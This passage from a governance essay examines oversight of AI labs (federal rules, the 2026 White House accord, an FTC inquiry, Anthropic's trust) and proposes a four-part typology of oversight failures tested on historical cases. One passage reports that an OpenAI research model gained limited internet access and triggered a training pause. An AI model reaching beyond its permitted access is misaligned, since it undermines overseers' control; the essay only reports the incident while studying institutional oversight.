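Most federal oversight of AI labs in the United States is voluntary. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, created the first federal framework for reviewing the most advanced models, but companies can decline to take part (Liu 2026). Mehta notes that the two federal agencies best placed to collect AI incident reports lack the power to require them. The EU's AI Act does require serious-incident reports for the most capable general-purpose models, but it mostly exempts tools that a lab builds only for its own use.

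Companies can also withdraw voluntary commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if it could not make a model safe enough. Thomas quotes the company's explanation that it no longer "made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" while competitors pressed ahead. This was not a failure of external oversight, because no outside body had a duty to enforce the promise. It may have been a failure of internal oversight if the Long-Term Benefit Trust objected and was overruled, but there is no public record of this.

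Competition also pushed Boeing to avoid simulator training for the 737 MAX, and the FAA had the authority to require it. No federal regulator had similar authority to hold Anthropic to its promise. If Anthropic's explanation is right, a rule binding all the labs would remove the problem, and the company should support one. How it responds when legislators propose one would be better evidence than its explanation.

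OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, the company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. On 28 September it also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was "pacing our progress" so that it could make confident claims about safety, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

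These pauses look unlike Fukushima, where TEPCO calculated the danger and kept the plant running, but they count as negative cases only if an overseer imposed them. If OpenAI's safety committee ordered a pause against executives' wishes, that would be valuable evidence that a lab's board can oversee it effectively. A pause the executives chose themselves would show restraint, but they could choose differently next time. The September incident also involved an internal research model, a kind that European rules mostly don't cover.

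On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised to adopt strong internal controls, work with an independent outside auditor, and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people. He also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

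Enron had all three of the promised safeguards, but its Audit Committee spent only minutes on Fastow's deals, and a specialist at the auditor expressed serious doubts only in private. One collapse can't show that the accord will fail, but it suggests that the labs should add safeguards such as a duty for auditors to report serious doubts to someone outside the company and enough time for directors to question the auditors.

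Securities law required Enron to have its accounts audited, and the SEC could punish it for false ones. The accord is weaker in that it states no penalty for a company that breaks it, although it says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that it was wise to trust self-policing so much, according to Rugaber and colleagues. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the same university, saw the accord as an attempt to balance innovation with regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the risks were real and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

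The Federal Trade Commission already has a legal duty to police unfair and deceptive business practices, so it doesn't depend on voluntary promises. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and CBS News reported that the agency was seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards. According to Axios, Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

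A subpoena could give the commission the company's internal record of a danger before a disaster, which the FAA lacked on MCAS. The commission's staff specialise in consumer protection, so they may still struggle to interpret that record. A company can also leave the commission little to call deceptive by publishing few safety promises. The inquiry has no outcome yet, so it is a rare case that a database's coders could start recording before anyone knows whether the oversight will fail.

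## A trial taxonomy and five coded cases

Coders would need categories that they all apply in the same way before they could record the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry or any other case. Political scientists usually call a set of such categories a typology and have argued for decades about how to build one.

### Rules for building a typology

Sartori (1970), in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, warned that researchers who compare many countries tend to stretch their concepts, making them cover more cases by leaving their required properties vague. Researchers can instead broaden a concept by openly dropping a required property. "Civil service", for example, requires a state, so it doesn't apply to a society without one, but "administration" requires less and "staff" less still. Saying that Japan's army "captured" the cabinet in 1931 would stretch regulatory capture, which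 requires an industry and a regulator. "An overseer's loss of real authority" requires neither, so it covers both the cabinet and the FAA without becoming vague.

A concept can also become so broad that it excludes nothing. Sartori's example is "group", which some theorists applied to everything in politics without explaining what would not count as a group. "Oversight failure" avoids this because it requires a formal duty to check, and so excludes Merrell's unsupervised American trials of thalidomide.

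*Comparing and Miscomparing* (Sartori, 1991) calls classes "cat-dogs" when their members differ too much for any general law to hold. A class that contains regulators, boards and governments with armies might be a cat-dog. Researchers can still use the same categories to describe where oversight broke down in each, even if the causes differ.

Collier, LaPorte and Seawright (2012) explain in *Putting Typologies to Work* how to divide a concept into types. The researcher names the overall concept, picks the dimensions on which its cases differ, and treats each combination of values on those dimensions as a type. One of their examples classifies the rewards that parties hand out at elections by whether the recipient already favours the party and whether the recipient is inclined to vote. Rewarding a supporter who might stay at home is "turnout buying", while rewarding an opponent who will vote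 anyway is "vote buying".

The types should not overlap, and together they should cover every case. The economist Albert Hirschman divided people's responses to a declining organisation into exit, voice and loyalty, but these overlap because someone can protest and then leave, or protest and stay. Collier and his co-authors fix this by asking separately whether the person left and whether they protested. Capture and override overlap in a similar way, because capture describes how an industry gained influence and override describes what happened to a decision. One episode can involve both, so a coder needs a separate field for each.

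The sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan complained of an "addiction to typology" and wanted researchers to measure degrees instead of sorting cases into types. Collier and colleagues reply that researchers have to decide what counts as an instance of something before they can measure how much of it there is. Duncan's complaint still partly applies to oversight, because an overseer may have half the information it needs, and a yes-or-no code can't record that.

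Researchers can also use a typology to explain outcomes. Bennett and Elman (2006), in *Qualitative Research*, distinguish typologies that define a type, those that sort cases into types, and those that predict an outcome for each combination of causes. For example, one theory holds that democracies keep peace with each other because they share norms. A researcher can define "parliamentary democracy", decide whether Britain and Germany are examples, and check whether they treat each other as the theory predicts. A theory may allow several routes to the same outcome, each with its own cell in the typology.

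The political scientists George and Bennett recommend asking the same general questions about every case. One aim was to discourage decision-makers from relying on a single historical analogy. Anyone at an AI lab who remembers OpenAI's board in 2023 may well be tempted to rely on that case alone.

### Four things an overseer can lack

The taxonomy below is an untested illustration based on the theories already described. It classifies cases mainly by what the overseer lacked. Coders ask four questions in order and stop at the first "no".

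| Question | Code if the answer is no | Theory behind it | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the overseer's own people have specific evidence of the problem in time? | Information | Aghion and Tirole on uninformed principals | Duties to disclose, independent testing |
| Did a law or charter let the overseer give a binding order? | Authority | Aghion and Tirole on formal authority | A new statute or charter clause |
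| Did the overseer give the order? | Will | Carpenter and Moss on capture, Hermalin and Weisbach on boards | Rules on appointments, funding and later jobs |
| Did the order take effect and last? | Enforcement | Feaver on punishment, Singh on choosing sides | Penalties, and allies whom the overseen party can't win over |

By definition, oversight held if all four answers are "yes", so the scheme can't explain why oversight holds. It only shows where oversight broke down. To explain a failure, researchers would still need the database's record of prior conditions, such as overload or urgency.

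Four yes-or-no questions allow 16 combinations of answers, and stopping at the first "no" reduces these to five codes. "Information" covers eight combinations, "authority" four, "will" two, and "enforcement" and "held" one each. Bennett and Elman list merging neighbouring cells as one of five ways to simplify a typology, and they warn that a typology with more than five or six yes-or-no variables becomes hard to manage. The drawback is that "information" doesn't show whether the overseer would have acted if it had known. That matters for the FAA, whose managers had overruled their own experts on other questions.

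Coders would also need rules for borderline cases:

- People on the overseen party's payroll don't count as the overseer's own, even if they check compliance on its behalf.
- An overseer that ignored warning signs in its own papers counts as informed, so Enron's directors would get "will".
- If the overseer gives way before issuing an order, the code is "will". If it gives way afterwards, the code is "enforcement".

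The timing rule is easy to apply but sometimes gives odd results. A regulator that withdrew an order after a friendly lunch with the company would be coded as "enforcement", although most people would call it captured. A second field partly makes up for this by recording whether the loss came about through concealment, pressure, defiance or a threat to withdraw cooperation.

The remaining fields record how long the episode took, who could have reversed the outcome, and how sure the coder is of the main code. Confidence is high if documents from the time support the code and no other code is plausible. It is medium if a coder could reach another code by reading one rule differently, and low if another code has equally good support. For a negative case, the coder enters "nothing" and notes which of the four the overseen party put under the most strain.

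### Five coded decisions

| Decision | What the overseer lacked | How the loss came about | Time taken | Who could have reversed the outcome | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The FAA approves the 737 MAX with MCAS, 2017 | Information | Concealment | Nearly four years | The FAA, once informed | Medium |
| OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, 2023 | Enforcement | Threat to withdraw cooperation | Four days | Employees, Microsoft | Medium |
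| Japan's cabinet resolves to stop the fighting in Manchuria from spreading, 1931 | Authority | Defiance | Four days | The emperor, the General Staff | Low |
| The FDA withholds approval of thalidomide, 1960–62 | Nothing (will under strain) | No loss, despite pressure | 18 months | Kelsey's superiors | High |
| De Gaulle forbids soldiers in Algeria to obey the rebels, 1961 | Nothing (enforcement under strain) | No loss, despite defiance | Five days | Undecided commanders | High |

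The reasons for the main codes are as follows.

- **737 MAX:** The FAA officials who let Boeing take MCAS out of the pilots' manual did not know about its redesign. Confidence is only medium because some of Boeing's authorized representatives knew of related dangers, and a coder who counted them as FAA staff would move on to "will".
- **OpenAI:** The directors had the right to dismiss Altman and used it, but they couldn't make the dismissal last once nearly all the staff threatened to leave. A coder who thinks a better explanation would have won over the staff may doubt that the board lacked the means.
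- **Manchuria:** The constitution placed the army under the emperor's command, so the cabinet could not give it orders.
- **Thalidomide:** Kelsey found the application inadequate and had the legal power to stop the countdown, and her superiors did not overrule her despite Merrell's complaints.
- **Algiers:** De Gaulle's order took effect within days, although the rebels had seized the city.

None of the three failures is coded "will". Adding Fukushima would fill that gap, because Japan's nuclear agency knew of the danger and issued no order.

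Reasonable coders would disagree most about Manchuria. One could stop at "authority", as in the table. Another could argue for "will", because the cabinet controlled the army's funding and so had a lawful way to resist, but agreed to pay for the troops from Korea. A third could treat the emperor and cabinet as one civilian government. The emperor had legal command and agreed that the fighting must not spread, yet the troops kept advancing, which suggests "enforcement".

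The choice of code affects which remedy a designer would consider. "Authority" suggests rewriting the constitution, "will" suggests protecting ministers who refuse to pay, and "enforcement" suggests punishing disobedient officers. More archival research might not settle the dispute, because the coders mainly disagree about who the overseer was. Separate records for the cabinet and the emperor would resolve that disagreement, although coders could still argue about the cabinet's use of its budget.

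### Four tests of usefulness

Sartori acknowledged that a classification can be logically correct and still be useless. A useful taxonomy of oversight failures would have to pass at least four tests.

**Independent coders agree.** Researchers could run this test now. Two coders who had not helped to write the rules could get a usable answer from 50 decisions, about half of which should be negative cases. Suppose they choose the same main code for 38 of the 50, and each of the five codes is equally common. Chance alone would produce 20% agreement, so kappa would be (0.76 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.70, with a margin of error of about 0.15 either way. Five cases would be far too few, because the margin would be more than three times as wide at the same rate of agreement.

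**Each category calls for a different remedy.** The remedies in the table of questions look different, but the same person wrote the categories and chose the remedies. In a fairer test, 12 people who draft laws or company charters would read the records of 20 failures, five from each category, with the codes removed. They would choose the most promising of the four kinds of remedy for each failure. If the categories meant nothing, their choices would match the table about a quarter of the time. If they kept choosing the same remedy for "will" and "enforcement", the two categories should probably become one. Researchers could also run this test now, but it would only show what practitioners expect to work. To learn what does work, researchers would have to follow overseers before and after a reform.

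**The scheme should fit cases that nobody used to build it.** The same 50 decisions could test this if someone who had not seen the taxonomy selected them. If one decision in 20 doesn't fit, a sample of 50 has about a 92% chance of containing at least one misfit. In the Deepwater Horizon case, a coder following the questions would probably enter "information" for the Minerals Management Service, which would hide the agency's shortage of money and skills. If many new cases had the same problem, the scheme would need a fifth category for capacity.

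**A designer learns more from the database than from the theories alone.** Someone who has read Aghion and Tirole already knows to ask what a board can find out. To measure what the coded cases add, researchers could give two groups of designers a summary of the theories and the founding rules of several little-known overseers. One group would also get the coded cases. The researchers would ask both groups where each overseer would fail, then compare the answers with what happened. They would need about 64 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. This test should wait until the database has at least the 50 coded decisions, because a poor result with five cases would be weak evidence about a larger collection.

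### Applying the scheme to Anthropic's trust

Suppose a designer wants to know whether Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could stop the release of a model that the trustees think is unsafe but the executives want to sell. The designer can ask all four questions about the Trust in its current form, continuing past the first "no", because the Trust could fail on any of them.

*Information.* The trust agreement, which may set out what the trustees can demand to see, is not public, so the entry is "unknown". In the 737 MAX case, Boeing's authorized representatives apparently never told the FAA about the ten-second simulator test, which suggests asking who inside the company must tell the trustees bad news. A right to documents may not be enough if employees are afraid to explain them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired, raised this concern in a letter to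 the company's own oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that the handling of their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They were parties to the dispute, but an oversight committee could check their account by interviewing staff in confidence.

*Authority.* The Trust's formal power over the board has grown. At first it could elect one of five directors, with a planned rise to three, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). By October 2026 it was entitled to elect four of seven. It can also remove directors, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The company's charter protects this power, since nobody can convert the Trust's special share into ordinary stock without the Trust's consent, as loops found. To halt a release, however, the trustees might have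 to replace directors who disagreed with them, and the new board would then have to instruct the chief executive. A designer would want to know how many days that takes, and whether the company could release the model in the meantime.

*Will.* The trustees have no financial stake and choose their own successors, both of which help. But they serve one-year terms, so the other trustees could decline to re-elect a troublesome one. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. If he is right, the trustees might not consider it their job to stop a release.

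*Enforcement* looks like the weakest point, because the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, on Mowshowitz's reading of the company's share filing. The closest precedents in the table are OpenAI, where enforcement failed, and Algiers, where it held. Both outcomes depended on whether subordinates followed the overseer. De Gaulle spoke directly to the conscripts, while OpenAI's directors gave the public a one-sentence reason and lost the staff. A designer might therefore give the trustees the right to address all employees and explain a decision in detail, and might also ask major investors and suppliers to promise not to hire the staff as a group during a dispute, if competition law allows it. These ideas come from two cases that differ in many other ways, so they are unproven suggestions.

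The table doesn't show how likely a confrontation is or how often a trust of this kind would win one. None of the five cases involves a party with a formal right to overrule its overseer. If Anthropic's founders and employees lawfully overruled the Trust, one coder might enter "authority" because the Trust's power had a legal limit, and another might enter "enforcement" because the Trust's decision did not last.

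The scheme also counts any victory for the overseer as a success. If the trustees blocked a harmless model, or one that would have helped defend against cyberattacks, the entry would still be "held". A designer who cares about the quality of decisions would need a separate field for whether the overseer was right, and coders would probably agree least on that field.

The answers could also change without anyone amending the Trust's rules. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to gain control of the company once enough founders leave, which would strengthen enforcement. But if AI systems take over most of the employees' work, a speech to the staff might no longer help the trustees, and none of the five cases shows what would replace it.
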